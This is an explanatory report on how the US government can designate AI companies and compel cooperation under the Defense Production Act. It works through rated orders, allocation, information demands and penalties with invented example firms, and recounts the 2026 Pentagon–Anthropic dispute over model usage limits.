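# Government designation of AI companies as strategic computing resources, and the duty to cooperate that can follow

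## What it means to designate an AI company as a strategic resource

A government designates a company when it formally places the company, or one of its facilities, products or services, in a legal category that can carry duties or exclusions. For an AI company, the duties might be to supply computing power, give officials early access to a model, report on what it is training, or protect its systems from theft. An exclusion might bar it from government contracts. *What Happens When Private AI Becomes National Infrastructure?* (Built In, 2026) compares the state's dependence on AI systems it does not own with its earlier dependence on railways in wartime, steel during industrial mobilisation and telecommunications in the surveillance era.

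As The Cairo Review recounted in *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a 2023 executive order by President Biden used the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make developers of powerful models share safety-test results and information about large computing clusters. The DPA is a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. By mid-2026 the US government had gone further with two leading developers. It had labelled Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a supply-chain risk, and had then restricted who could use the company's newest models. It had also asked OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to hold back a release. These measures rest on different powers, and the companies could have refused only some of them.

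### What governments want, and who holds it

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) attributes AI capabilities to data, algorithms and compute, plus the people who combine them. Compute is processing capacity, conveniently measured in accelerator-hours (one AI chip running for one hour). Developers use compute first to train a model and then to run copies of it for users. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model.

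A government that wants help from this industry may want any of six things, and they sit in different hands.

| What a government may want | Who can provide it |
|---|---|
| Compute: chip time for training or running models | The computing provider that owns the data centre; the developer, if it owns or has reserved chips; the chip supplier, for new capacity |
| Access: the ability to use a model | The developer, often through a provider that hosts the model |
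| Model weights | The developer, though copies may sit on a provider's machines |
| Staff knowledge: how to train, adapt and operate the model | The developer's employees |
| Information: test results, planned training runs, incidents | The developer for its models, the provider for the use of its chips |
| Security: protection against theft and sabotage | The developer and the provider, each for its own systems |

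Developers usually limit how a model can be used, through contracts, training, or both. A usage policy is a set of contract terms restricting what customers may do with the model, and the parties can rewrite it in an afternoon. Trained-in safeguards are limits on the model's behaviour that come from its training, so a new contract doesn't change them. Changing them generally takes more technical work, by someone with the model's weights and the expertise to modify them. An official who asks for "the model without restrictions" may therefore be asking for new contract terms or for weeks of engineering.

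The split in control matters in practice. In May 2026 the White House approved a secret $9 billion request for chips and infrastructure for the spy agencies, according to *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a New York Times article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. The agencies could not test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks because the networks had too few of the Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips those versions needed. Amazon Web Services, which runs most of the classified cloud in data centres physically separate from its commercial ones, could not convert commercial sites quickly. An order addressed to OpenAI would have been close to useless, because OpenAI had the model but Nvidia made the chips and Amazon had the data centres.

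Four days after that report first appeared, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote to the leaders of Congress asking for "strategic compute", meaning a dedicated and ready supply of chips, data centres, energy and technical operators for running the most advanced models (Lehane, 2026). The letter cites Los Alamos National Laboratory, which could run OpenAI's o3 model for national security research because it already had a suitable supercomputer, Venado. Lehane compares strategic compute with the Strategic Petroleum Reserve but acknowledges that the two differ. One important difference is that oil keeps in storage, whereas Nvidia typically releases a better chip every year. Lehane also asks that the compute be "refreshable", which makes it an ongoing expense more than a stockpile. OpenAI sells the models that such a supply would run, so it has a commercial interest in the proposal.

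Chip suppliers matter more than they did a year or two ago. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, found in May that chip production was replacing electric power as the tightest limit on new compute, and expected that to last at least another year. Chips are also easier to govern than the other inputs. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons: large clusters are detectable, an owner can physically exclude others from a chip, chip time is easy to measure, and very few companies make chips. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and hard to restrict. A government can therefore order a number of accelerator-hours and check whether it got them, but it would find it much harder to enforce an order for a research team's best ideas.

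Location also complicates designation, because a company's headquarters and operations can be in different countries. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, counted the positions that countries occupy in the AI supply chain. Companies headquartered in Switzerland accounted for nine positions, and operations on Swiss soil for one. Vietnam had one position through its own firms and four on its territory. They note that neither kind of link establishes government control by itself. A government may have legal reach over a head office whose data centres are abroad, or over a data centre whose owner is under another government's jurisdiction.

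### An idea that no statute names

"Strategic computing resource" is a descriptive term, and as of December 2026, English-language web searches turn up no statute with a category of that name. Similar phrases are common in policy writing, where they carry no legal weight. For example, American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls data centres "valuable strategic assets" because so many public functions now run on them.

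The nearest match by name is the National Strategic Computing Reserve, which the National Science and Technology Council, a White House advisory body, proposed in *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021). The plan grew out of a consortium of 43 members that pooled supercomputers for research on COVID-19. It is modelled on the Merchant Marine and the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, civilian ships and aircraft that the military can call on in a crisis. Providers would join voluntarily through agreements negotiated in advance, and the government would reimburse them or fund extra capacity, with about 20% of spare capacity as the rule of thumb. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, lists a pilot programme office for the reserve, whose activities include a tabletop exercise and a workshop.

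Other legal categories come near the idea from different sides:

- The DPA covers "materials, services, and facilities" needed for national defence, and lets the government put its own orders first.
- Critical infrastructure is the category for systems whose failure would seriously harm a country; CyberScoop reported on groups that want AI included, which would open federal services and tools to the industry.
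- A supply-chain risk designation keeps a supplier's products out of government systems and contracts.
- A Montana statute does define computational resources, very broadly, but MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, describes it as a law on the right to use computing power, so it points away from compulsion.
- China is building a National Integrated Computing Network to pool the capacity of public and private data centres, as RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes.

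### Three kinds of label, and why a label may do nothing

These categories fall into three groups by effect. An importance label marks a company or system as one the country depends on. A priority label puts the government's needs ahead of other customers'. An exclusion label bars the company from something, usually public contracts. People use the word "strategic" when arguing for all three, which is one reason the public debate gets confusing.

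A label of strategic importance can have no legal force. The clearest case is in the DPA, which has designated energy as a "strategic and critical material" since 1980. The same sentence of the law, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, states that the designation gives the president no new authority over the mandatory allocation or pricing of fuel or electricity. Congress granted a power to allocate supplies for energy production in a separate section, which requires the president to find, among other things, that the supplies are scarce, critical and essential for purposes such as producing or conserving energy. An oil company would have to read that section to learn what it owes the government. Similarly, designating an AI company as a "strategic computing resource" would give the company no new duty unless the law also attached a power to that label.

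The priority label differs because it gives the government power to compel a company. Under the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, the DPA's central section, the president can require a company to accept a defence order and perform it before its other work.

Exclusion labels put pressure on a company through what it loses, without creating a duty to supply anything. The government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 27 February 2026, after the company refused to drop its limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Deccan Herald's *AI Ethics* reports that officials indicated the ban would also cover any contractor doing business with Anthropic, but the law professor Alan Rozenshtein thought they could at most stop contractors from using Anthropic's products on particular defence contracts. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that in the same spring the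 White House chief of staff authorised the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, to keep using an advanced Anthropic model. One part of the government was finalising a contract with a company that another part had labelled a threat. Each label depends on the powers of a particular agency, so it doesn't establish the whole government's view of a company.

### Four strengths of cooperation

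What a company has to do depends on how strongly the government can insist. In increasing order of strength, the government can make a request, set a condition in a contract or licence, issue a legal order, or take control.

Suppose a developer called Tarn Labs, invented for this example, has trained a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, and rents 10,000 AI chips from a cloud company. The defence department wants the model, a few engineers to set it up, and 2,000 of the chips for 30 days, or 1.44 million accelerator-hours (2,000 × 24 × 30).

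If officials make a request, Tarn can agree, bargain or refuse, and a refusal breaks no law. But such a choice may not be entirely free. *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of trusted partners because the White House had asked it to. Earlier that month the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its latest models, so OpenAI had a recent example of government compulsion. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* describes the administration's new model reviews as "nominally voluntary". The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate* reports that by October Michael, a senior Pentagon official, was openly promising to use export controls and other tools against AI companies that did not cooperate.

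With a condition, the government gives Tarn something it wants, perhaps a defence contract or an export licence, only if Tarn provides the chip time. Tarn can still refuse, but it then loses the contract or licence. Such arrangements can be cooperative. IFP, another think tank, proposes faster permits and easier energy financing alongside a partnership to improve security at AI companies, because it argues that developers racing one another will underinvest in protecting their models.

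Under a legal order, Tarn must hand over the accelerator-hours unless it persuades a court or the agency that it need not. Commerce's restriction on Anthropic was also binding, and the company complied even though it disputed the reasons. Because Tarn does not own its chips, the order could go to Tarn or to its cloud company. The first would make Tarn give up hours it has rented, while the second could push Tarn, as an ordinary customer, down the queue, and Tarn might learn of it from a service notice.

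In the last and strongest form, officials run the cluster themselves or the state acquires the company. The Cairo Review places formal seizure at the far end of a long continuum and calls it unlikely in the United States without a crisis, partly because a takeover would raise hard questions about compensation, intellectual property and the Constitution. A small stake bought by agreement would give the government a vote and some influence, but well short of control. President Trump said in June 2026 that the administration would "look into" a public ownership stake in AI companies, as Buntz (2026) reported in *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*.

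How binding a demand is doesn't depend on how much it asks of a company. The Cairo Review sketches an escalation in state involvement, from visibility (such as reporting and model evaluations) to conditional permission for some training runs and releases, and then to operational integration, where the government directs capacity and has priority access to hardware. But a company can be under a binding order to file a one-page report, or can volunteer half its chips. The same demand can also become more or less binding over time. The executive order of June 2026 invites developers to submit models for review up to 30 days before release, while a bill by Senator Mark Warner would make access to such models mandatory, still without requiring approval for release, according to the law firm King & Spalding.

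### What makes a US order lawful

An American official cannot order Tarn Labs to do anything just because its chips are important. To issue a lawful order, the official needs a statute that authorizes it, a delegation from the president if the statute gives the power to the president, and any finding the statute requires. A court can then review the order.

Executive Order 13909, issued on 18 March 2020 in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, shows most of the chain in one document. It is printed in the U.S. Code below the DPA's priority section and relies on powers that the DPA gives to the president. Because the president doesn't have time to manage ventilator deliveries, the order delegates those powers over health and medical resources to the Secretary of Health and Human Services.

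A general law, the U.S. Code's *General authorization to delegate functions; publication of delegations*, governs such hand-overs. It lets the president delegate functions to the head of a department or agency, or to another official whose appointment needs the Senate's consent. According to FindLaw's copy of the law, the delegation must be in writing and appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and the president can revoke it at any time. A White House adviser who calls Tarn without such a delegation is making a request, even if it sounds like an order.

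Before using the power, an official must also make a finding, which is a factual conclusion required by law. How strict the requirement is depends on what the government wants to do. To place a single priority order, the president must deem it necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence and must find the company capable of performing it. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without disrupting the market enough to cause appreciable hardship. The president made this stricter finding for protective equipment and ventilators in the 2020 order. The less strict test would probably be enough for Tarn's 2,000 chips, but a plan to ration AI chips among all developers would require the stricter finding.

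Even then, no company had to do anything, because Executive Order 13909 named no manufacturer and directed the secretary to issue the orders and rules needed to carry it out. A company's duty arises when it receives a specific order, and it goes no further than the statute allows. The DPA's priority power, for example, excludes employment contracts, so the department might use it to get Tarn's services but could not use it to make one of Tarn's engineers take a government job.

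Tarn could argue in court that the statute does not cover what the government wants, that the official had no delegated power, or that nobody made the required finding. It would have to base its case on the statute or the constitution rather than on Executive Order 13909, which, like many others, states that it creates no right enforceable against the government. Built In's opinion essay notes that courts have historically deferred broadly to the government on defence and foreign affairs, but that labels that damage a company's ability to operate may raise questions of due process (fair procedure). That deference probably helps the government most on the finding, which is a judgement about defence needs, and least on whether anyone signed and published the delegation.

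## Issuing a priority order under the US Defense Production Act

An official who wants to send a priority order should first check that the DPA is still in force. As of 5 December 2026, most of the Act will expire in six days unless Congress renews it. Those provisions were due to expire on 30 September, but section 2004 of the stopgap spending law, H.R. 6500, extended them to 11 December (Congressional Record, 2026). President Trump signed the bill on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026), so they did not lapse.

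The Defense Production Act has lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years, for about ten months in 1990–91 and again in October and November 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), which also counts at least 53 reauthorisations since 1950. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, a law firm note, explains that during a lapse agencies cannot issue new rated contracts (contracts that a company must put ahead of its other work) or add a rating to an existing contract. They can arguably still place new rated orders under umbrella contracts that they rated before the lapse. A department worried about another lapse on 11 December could therefore sign a rated umbrella contract for computing now and place orders under it later.

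The power to issue rated orders can expire, but four sections of the Act are permanent: 50 U.S.C. § 4514, which bars wage and price controls without Congress's approval; § 4557, which protects companies that comply; § 4558, on voluntary agreements among competitors, which a later section of this report covers; and § 4565, the basis for reviewing foreign investments.

The House included a longer renewal of the Act, through 2031, in its version of the annual defence bill, which it passed by 216 votes to 212, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY '27 NDAA*. Negotiators were still working on the final text in late November. The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists another short extension among the likely outcomes.

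### Who can issue an order for computing

The DPA gives its powers to the president, and Executive Order 13603 of March 2012 divides them among departments by type of resource. Agriculture is responsible for food, Energy for all forms of energy, Health and Human Services for health resources, Transportation for civil transport, Defense for water, and Commerce for "industrial resources", which in effect means everything else. Commerce's rating rules, part 700 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2025), make up the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, or DPAS. The order doesn't list computing services separately, so they most naturally fall to Commerce. Practice supports that reading, since the government regularly uses priority ratings to buy software and IT services (Rozenshtein 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*).

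The limits of Commerce's authority could still cause problems. Its rules do not apply to communications services covered by a separate executive order on emergency communications. Renting chips in a data centre probably isn't such a service, but leasing the fibre between two data centres might be. If a data centre needs more electricity to fill an order, Commerce can't order the supply, because the Department of Energy has that authority.

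Commerce rarely places the orders itself. It authorises other agencies, such as the defence department, to put priority ratings on their own purchases for approved programmes. Under Executive Order 13603, a senior official (the defence secretary, for military programmes) must first determine in writing that the programme is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence. The government makes this finding, the lighter of the DPA's two, once for a programme, and a contracting officer then relies on it for thousands of purchases.

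"National defense" covers much more than the armed forces. The definition, which the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) reproduces, includes military and energy production, military or critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations, homeland security, stockpiling, space, emergency preparedness, the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure, and "any directly related activity". Running a model for military planners easily fits this definition, and using one to find security holes in power station software probably does too. Providing cheaper computing to universities, or trying to stay ahead of China in general, would need a closer link to something on the list.

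### Writing the order

A rated order has four required elements:

- a priority rating, made up of a level (DO or DX) and a symbol for the programme, such as A7 for defence electronics and communications equipment;
- a required delivery date, for which "as soon as possible" doesn't count;
- the signature or name of someone authorised to sign rated orders;
- a statement that the order is certified for national defence use and that the recipient must follow the DPAS rules.

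DO orders take priority over all unrated work, and DX orders take priority over both. The programme symbol has no effect on priority. According to the Defense Logistics Agency, a DX rating needs the explicit approval of the Secretary of War (the administration's current name for the defence secretary). The Commerce Department can also issue a directive that takes priority over both DO and DX orders.

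If any of the four elements is missing, the order is an ordinary purchase order. The Department of Commerce (2025) warns in its guide for recipients that a company that prioritizes such an order anyway has no protection against claims from customers whose orders it delayed. A provider's lawyer should check all four elements before anyone changes the schedule. The regulation has no authority outside the United States, so a rated order can't cover a cluster in Norway even if its owner has an office in Virginia.

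The recipient must answer in writing, within a time that depends on the type of order:

| Type of order | Time to accept or reject, from receipt |
|---|---|
| DO | 15 working days |
| DX | 10 working days |
| Emergency preparedness, to prepare for an imminent hazard | The time set in the order, at least 12 hours |
| Emergency preparedness, after a hazard has occurred | The time set in the order, at least 6 hours |

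The emergency periods apply only if the order contains an extra sentence stating its purpose and the deadline. A company that accepts an order and later finds that it will be late must tell the customer immediately. If it does so by phone, it must confirm in writing within one working day.

A company that receives a DO order on 10 December 2026 would not have to answer until around the end of the month, and the DPA may have lapsed by then. Contracts already in force survive a lapse, but it is less clear whether an order that nobody has accepted would. A careful agency would therefore get the company's acceptance before the DPA expires.

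### Accepting it, or refusing

A company must generally accept a rated order, at the same prices and on the same terms it would offer for a comparable unrated order. If it can't deliver by the required date, it must reject the order and offer the earliest date it can meet. Ordinary commercial commitments don't excuse missing the date, but rated orders it has already accepted can. A new DO order can't displace any earlier rated order, and a new DX order can't displace an earlier DX order.

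The Code of Federal Regulations also lists five grounds on which a company may refuse if it wants to, provided it doesn't discriminate among customers:

- The buyer won't meet the seller's regular terms of sale or payment. A provider that always requires prepayment can insist on it.
- The seller doesn't supply the item or perform the service. Whether an altered AI model counts as such an item is a dispute for the next section.
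- The seller makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.
- The buyer is a private company that makes the item or performs the service itself. A defence contractor with its own AI cluster would run into this one, but the government never does.
- Accepting would violate another Commerce order under the DPA or related laws.

The own-use ground for refusing an order matters most for developers that own their chips. A developer that trains its models on its own cluster and has never rented out chip time could refuse an order for that time. If it has rented some out, it must accept rated orders up to the quantity or the share of production that it sold in the two years before the order, whichever is greater. A developer that rented a tenth of its cluster to a partner during that period would therefore have to accept rated orders for at least that share.

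All five grounds for refusal apply only "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so the department can remove any of them in a particular case. Even a company that only asks Commerce for advice on a refusal might receive a directive in response.

### A worked example

Tarn Labs, the invented developer from the previous section, rents its 10,000 chips from Halden Compute, a cloud company that is also invented. Halden has 100,000 accelerators in one American data centre, which gives it 2.4 million accelerator-hours a day (100,000 × 24). Customers have contracted for 90% of this, or 2.16 million hours. On a Monday, Halden receives a DO order from the defence department for 600,000 hours a day for 30 days, starting five weeks later.

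Halden's business is renting out computing time on its chips, so it can't reject the order on the ground that the chips are only for its own use or that it doesn't perform the service. It can also meet the delivery date, so it must accept the order if the department agrees to its usual terms.

It then has to find the hours. Under the scheduling rules, a company has to change other customers' schedules only if it can't meet the rated order's dates any other way. Halden's idle chips supply 240,000 hours a day, which leaves 360,000 to come from commercial customers:

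600,000 − 240,000 = 360,000

360,000 ÷ 2,160,000 = 1/6

If Halden cuts everyone equally, Tarn loses 40,000 of its 240,000 hours a day, the output of about 1,667 chips. The rules put rated work ahead of unrated work but let Halden decide how to divide the cuts among its unrated customers, so it might start with those on cheap interruptible contracts. Equal cuts could also do disproportionate damage. A training run spreads one calculation over thousands of chips, and its operators may need to stop and reconfigure it if they lose a sixth of them. Cutting off one customer completely for a month might do less total harm than taking a little from each of ten customers.

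The figures also assume that all of the idle 10% of chips are spare, but a provider keeps some in reserve to replace chips that fail. If Halden can safely release only half of its idle capacity, it has to take 480,000 hours from customers, or two-ninths of the hours they have booked.

Earlier rated orders also affect how much commercial customers lose. If 720,000 of the committed hours already went to other DO orders, Halden couldn't reassign them to the new one. The 360,000 hours would have to come from the remaining 1.44 million, and commercial customers would lose a quarter of their hours instead of a sixth. If the new order had a DX rating, Halden could also take hours from the DO orders when necessary.

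Halden would probably need specific authority from an agency to use the rating to buy more chips and so spare its customers. A company filling a rated order must pass the rating on to the suppliers whose goods or services it needs for the job, and so on down the supply chain. But without that authority, it can't use the rating to get production equipment or equipment for expanding its plant, which probably includes new accelerators for the data centre. Even with authority, Halden would move up the chip maker's queue but the factory's capacity would stay the same, so another buyer would wait longer.

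### Allocation, and control of the civilian market

A rated order accompanies a purchase. Allocation, the other power in § 4511(a), lets the government decide who may use a resource and for what, even when it isn't buying anything. Under the U.S. Code, the president chooses the manner, conditions and extent of any allocation, guided by what seems necessary or appropriate for national defence, and the power covers services and facilities as well as materials.

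Commerce's rules provide for three types of allocation order. A set-aside might require Halden to keep 5% of its chips free for future rated orders. A directive could make it stop one kind of work or divert chips from one use to another. An allotment would cap how much of a resource can go to a given purpose, such as the accelerator-hours available for training consumer chatbots. Under the eCFR (2026), the government's online version of its regulations, a company has to accept an allocation order and can't charge more because of it. Inside Government Contracts' *New Rule Imposes Tighter Deadlines on DPAS Orders* (2014) notes that the government can publish an order in the Federal Register addressed to all manufacturers of a product, without naming them, so a company could miss an order that applies to it.

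Rozenshtein cites the work of James Baker, a former military appeals judge, who found that the government has barely used its allocation power since it rationed copper and aluminium in the Korean War. Courts have even less recent experience with it. Decades of routine practice support a rated order to Halden, but a scheme to ration AI chips would rest mostly on the statute's broad wording.

If the scheme controls the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, § 4511(b) also requires the stricter finding on scarcity and market disruption described in the previous section. If the government needs 600,000 hours a day, it can take them from Halden with little effect on the rest of the market. But if it needs a quarter of the country's AI chips, sending rated orders to whichever providers have them would leave some customers with nothing and others unaffected. Rationing everyone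 might then be less disruptive, which is roughly what the president would have to find. The chip shortage that CNAS described would help to show scarcity, but it wouldn't settle whether the disruption requirement is met.

The presidential finding of scarcity is almost certainly not required for every use of the priorities and allocations powers, although the Congressional Research Service describes it as a general condition. The statute's text applies the requirement more narrowly, and the Defense Logistics Agency puts a DO or DX rating on all its acquisitions, which it could not do if each one needed a finding.

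Whether chip time is a "material" seems to be untested. Section 4511(a) covers materials, services and facilities, while § 4511(b) mentions only material. Government lawyers could argue that cloud hours are a service, so rationing them needs no special finding. Halden would answer that controlling the hours also controls the chips, which are a material.

### Demanding information

The government would find it hard to choose a sensible number of hours to order without knowing how many chips Halden has and how many are free. Title VII of the DPA lets the president obtain information from any person when necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the Act. The government must keep this information confidential in most cases.

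President Biden's 2023 order on AI, Executive Order 14110, relied on this power. Section 4.2 required developers to report their training activities, how they protected their model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Pending a more detailed definition from the Commerce Department, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters also had to report if a cluster had a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second in a single data centre with fast internal networking.

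Halden is a convenient size for seeing what these numbers mean. If each of its accelerators can do 10¹⁵ operations per second, about what an Nvidia H100 manages on paper, then 100,000 of them reach exactly 10²⁰. Real training runs get less than the theoretical maximum. At 40%, the whole cluster would need 2.5 million seconds to perform 10²⁶ operations:

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10²⁰) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 29 days

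That comes to some 69 million accelerator-hours. A developer renting a few hundred chips for a month would have been nowhere near the line.

President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting duty. The statutory power remains as long as Congress keeps the DPA in force, so this or a later president could use it again. Its scope is uncertain. A count of accelerators plainly helps the government administer a law about industrial capacity. Red-team results fit less obviously, since the government can schedule chip time without knowing whether a model will help with a cyberattack. Requiring a company to report is also very different from compelling it to work. Rozenshtein thinks the episode makes it harder for a developer to argue that the DPA doesn't cover AI at all, but doesn't make every later demand lawful.

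### Penalties and protection

Wilfully disobeying a rated order or an allocation order is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to one year in prison, or both. Companies that withhold information required under Title VII face the same maximum fine.

The fine is tiny for an AI company. If Halden charges $2 for an accelerator-hour (an assumed price), the 360,000 hours it takes from customers each day bring in $720,000, so a $10,000 fine equals 20 minutes of that revenue. The threat of prison for the people who decide to refuse is more serious. The government can also ask a court to order compliance, and continued refusal would then be contempt.

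The DPA also protects those who comply. Under § 4557, no one is liable for damages or penalties for anything that results directly or indirectly from complying with a rule or order under the Act, even if a court later declares it invalid. If Tarn sues over its missing 40,000 hours a day, Halden has a defence. Because this section does not expire, the defence should still apply if the DPA lapses halfway through the 30 days.

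The defence covers only what results from complying with the order, so Halden would have a weaker defence if it cut customers by a third when a sixth was enough, or if it used the order as an excuse to drop a customer it disliked. A foreign customer whose contract is under English law might sue in London, where a judge may see an American statute differently. The defence also doesn't compensate anyone. Tarn's training run is still late, and a later section on compensation discusses who bears such losses.

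### Contesting an order

Halden's easiest option is to reject the order on a listed ground, in writing and within the deadline. If two rated orders conflict, it should ask Commerce for "special priorities assistance", and Commerce will help decide which to fill first.

Halden can also ask Commerce for an adjustment or exception, on the ground that the order causes it exceptional hardship that others in its position don't suffer, or that the result is contrary to the Act's purpose. If Commerce refuses, Halden has 45 days to appeal within the department. It must keep performing the order during both steps unless Commerce grants interim relief in writing. This is a serious weakness for a 30-day order, which could easily end before the appeal is decided.

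The remaining option is to challenge the priority order in court. Rozenshtein, drawing on the lawyer Charlie Bullock, expects that a company in real disagreement would comply under protest and immediately seek a temporary restraining order, which a court can sometimes grant within days. Complying first is also safer, because a company that refuses and turns out to be wrong has committed a crime. If it complies and the priority order turns out to be unlawful, § 4557 still protects it from its customers' claims. To grant a restraining order, a court will usually want to see harm that money can't repair. Lost rental income is easily repaid, so Halden would do better to bring evidence of customers leaving for good or of ruined training runs.

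Often the government never issues an order. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic unless it accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Rozenshtein thought Hegseth didn't need to win in court as long as the threat was credible enough to change the company's behaviour. The threat didn't change Anthropic's behaviour, and the supply-chain risk designation followed. A similar threat may work better on a cloud provider with less at stake in the dispute.

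### What H.R. 7688 would change

The DPA Modernization Act, H.R. 7688, would extend the expiring powers to 30 September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 on 15 April 2026, but as of August it had no companion bill in the Senate. It may become law through the defence bill, since an amendment to that bill, filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June, contains the same limits on controlling the civilian market.

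The president can currently use the priority power when it is "necessary or appropriate" for national defence. The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) strikes "or appropriate", which may be the most important change for anyone facing a priority order. Halden could then argue that an order wasn't necessary because another provider had idle chips for sale at the market price, though courts would probably still defer to the president's judgement.

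The bill would also limit the powers to a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. It puts this condition inside § 4511(b), alongside the findings for controlling the civilian market, so the condition is better read as applying to rationing and not to ordinary rated orders, though the Congressional Research Service suggests that it could restrict the priority power in general. On the narrower reading, Halden's order would not need an emergency, but a chip-rationing scheme would. The scheme would also have to end after a year, with one possible extension of up to 180 days if the president personally reports to Congress that it is essential. Presidents can declare national emergencies on their own, so the time limit looks like the stronger restraint.

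By contrast, another clause in the bill would let officials waive or revise "relevant regulations" to speed up the purchase of critical technologies under these powers. The bill doesn't define "relevant". If AI chips or models count as critical technologies, an agency might try to waive parts of the rating rules, including the 15 days that Halden has to answer.

The maximum fine would rise from $10,000 to $100,000, equal to a little over three hours of Halden's displaced business. The government could no longer demand sensitive personal data, which would matter to a company holding millions of users' conversations. Nor could it use the DPA to acquire a stake of 15% or more in a company. A new subcommittee on emerging technology, including AI and semiconductors, would study how such technologies affect national defence but could not order anything from the companies that make them.

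## How far an order can reach into the AI model and its terms of use

Halden's chips do the same work whoever rents them, so an order for chip time only raises questions about how much and when. But a developer usually limits what customers may do with its model, and the government may want the model without those limits. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026 was over such limits. The Pentagon never issued a DPA order, so no court ruled on one, but its threat to issue one led lawyers to work out what such an order could require.

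### The ultimatum of February 2026

Rozenshtein recounts that the Pentagon had originally accepted Anthropic's usage restrictions as part of its contract. In January it adopted a policy of requiring "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts, which a later section covers. On Tuesday 24 February, Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until Friday evening to accept those terms. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reports that if Amodei refused, the Pentagon would either cut ties and declare the company a supply-chain risk, or use the DPA to make it tailor its model to the military's needs. Claude was then the only AI model running on the military's classified systems, so the Pentagon had no ready substitute, and a defence official told Axios, "We need them and we need them now."

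Amodei responded publicly two days later in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence and for partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine, but refused its use for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human involved. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and Amodei argued that powerful AI could assemble these scattered records into a picture of any person's whole life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mostly because he thought current models weren't reliable enough to run them, though he believed such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. He said the Pentagon had not accepted an offer of joint research to improve their reliability.

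The Pentagon maintained that it had no interest in either prohibited use, the Associated Press reported. Hegseth objected to a company setting the terms on which the military makes operational decisions. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), in *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat*, a law firm's analysis that is mostly critical of the Pentagon, see merit in this objection because Congress, the courts and the chain of command hold the military to account, and a software vendor's contract is an odd place to add another check. Amodei said that, to Anthropic's knowledge, the two prohibitions had not held back the military's use of its models. So on both sides' accounts, the prohibitions weren't blocking anything the Pentagon planned to do, and the dispute was about who gets to decide how the military uses the models.

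The DPA threat faded before the deadline, and the Pentagon moved to exclude Anthropic rather than compel it to cooperate. On Thursday the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that if Anthropic did not agree by 5:01 p.m. on Friday, the department would end the partnership and deem the company a supply-chain risk. AP interpreted this as a sign that officials were backing away from the DPA. A few hours before the deadline, *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had said it could not accept the Pentagon's "best and final" offer. On Friday night President Trump directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools, according to *Trump vs Anthropic* (Business Today, 2026). A later section covers the consequences.

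Amodei called the two threats contradictory, since one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. They are somewhat easier to reconcile than he suggested, because a department can need a product and distrust its supplier. But government lawyers would have found it awkward to defend a DPA order for Claude while their colleagues told contractors to remove it.

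The threat could return. In September 2026, Trump said that existing laws, including the DPA, already let the government rein in AI, but experts warned that nobody had tested those laws against frontier models (Phillips, 2026, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*).

### An existing product or a new one

Rozenshtein asks two legal questions. The first is whether the DPA lets the government compel a company to provide something it doesn't currently make. The second is whether a particular demand is for an existing product or a new one. If the demand only changes the terms on which a company sells an existing product, the government has a reasonable case. If it amounts to a demand for a new product, the outcome depends on whether a court decides that the DPA lets the government compel one.

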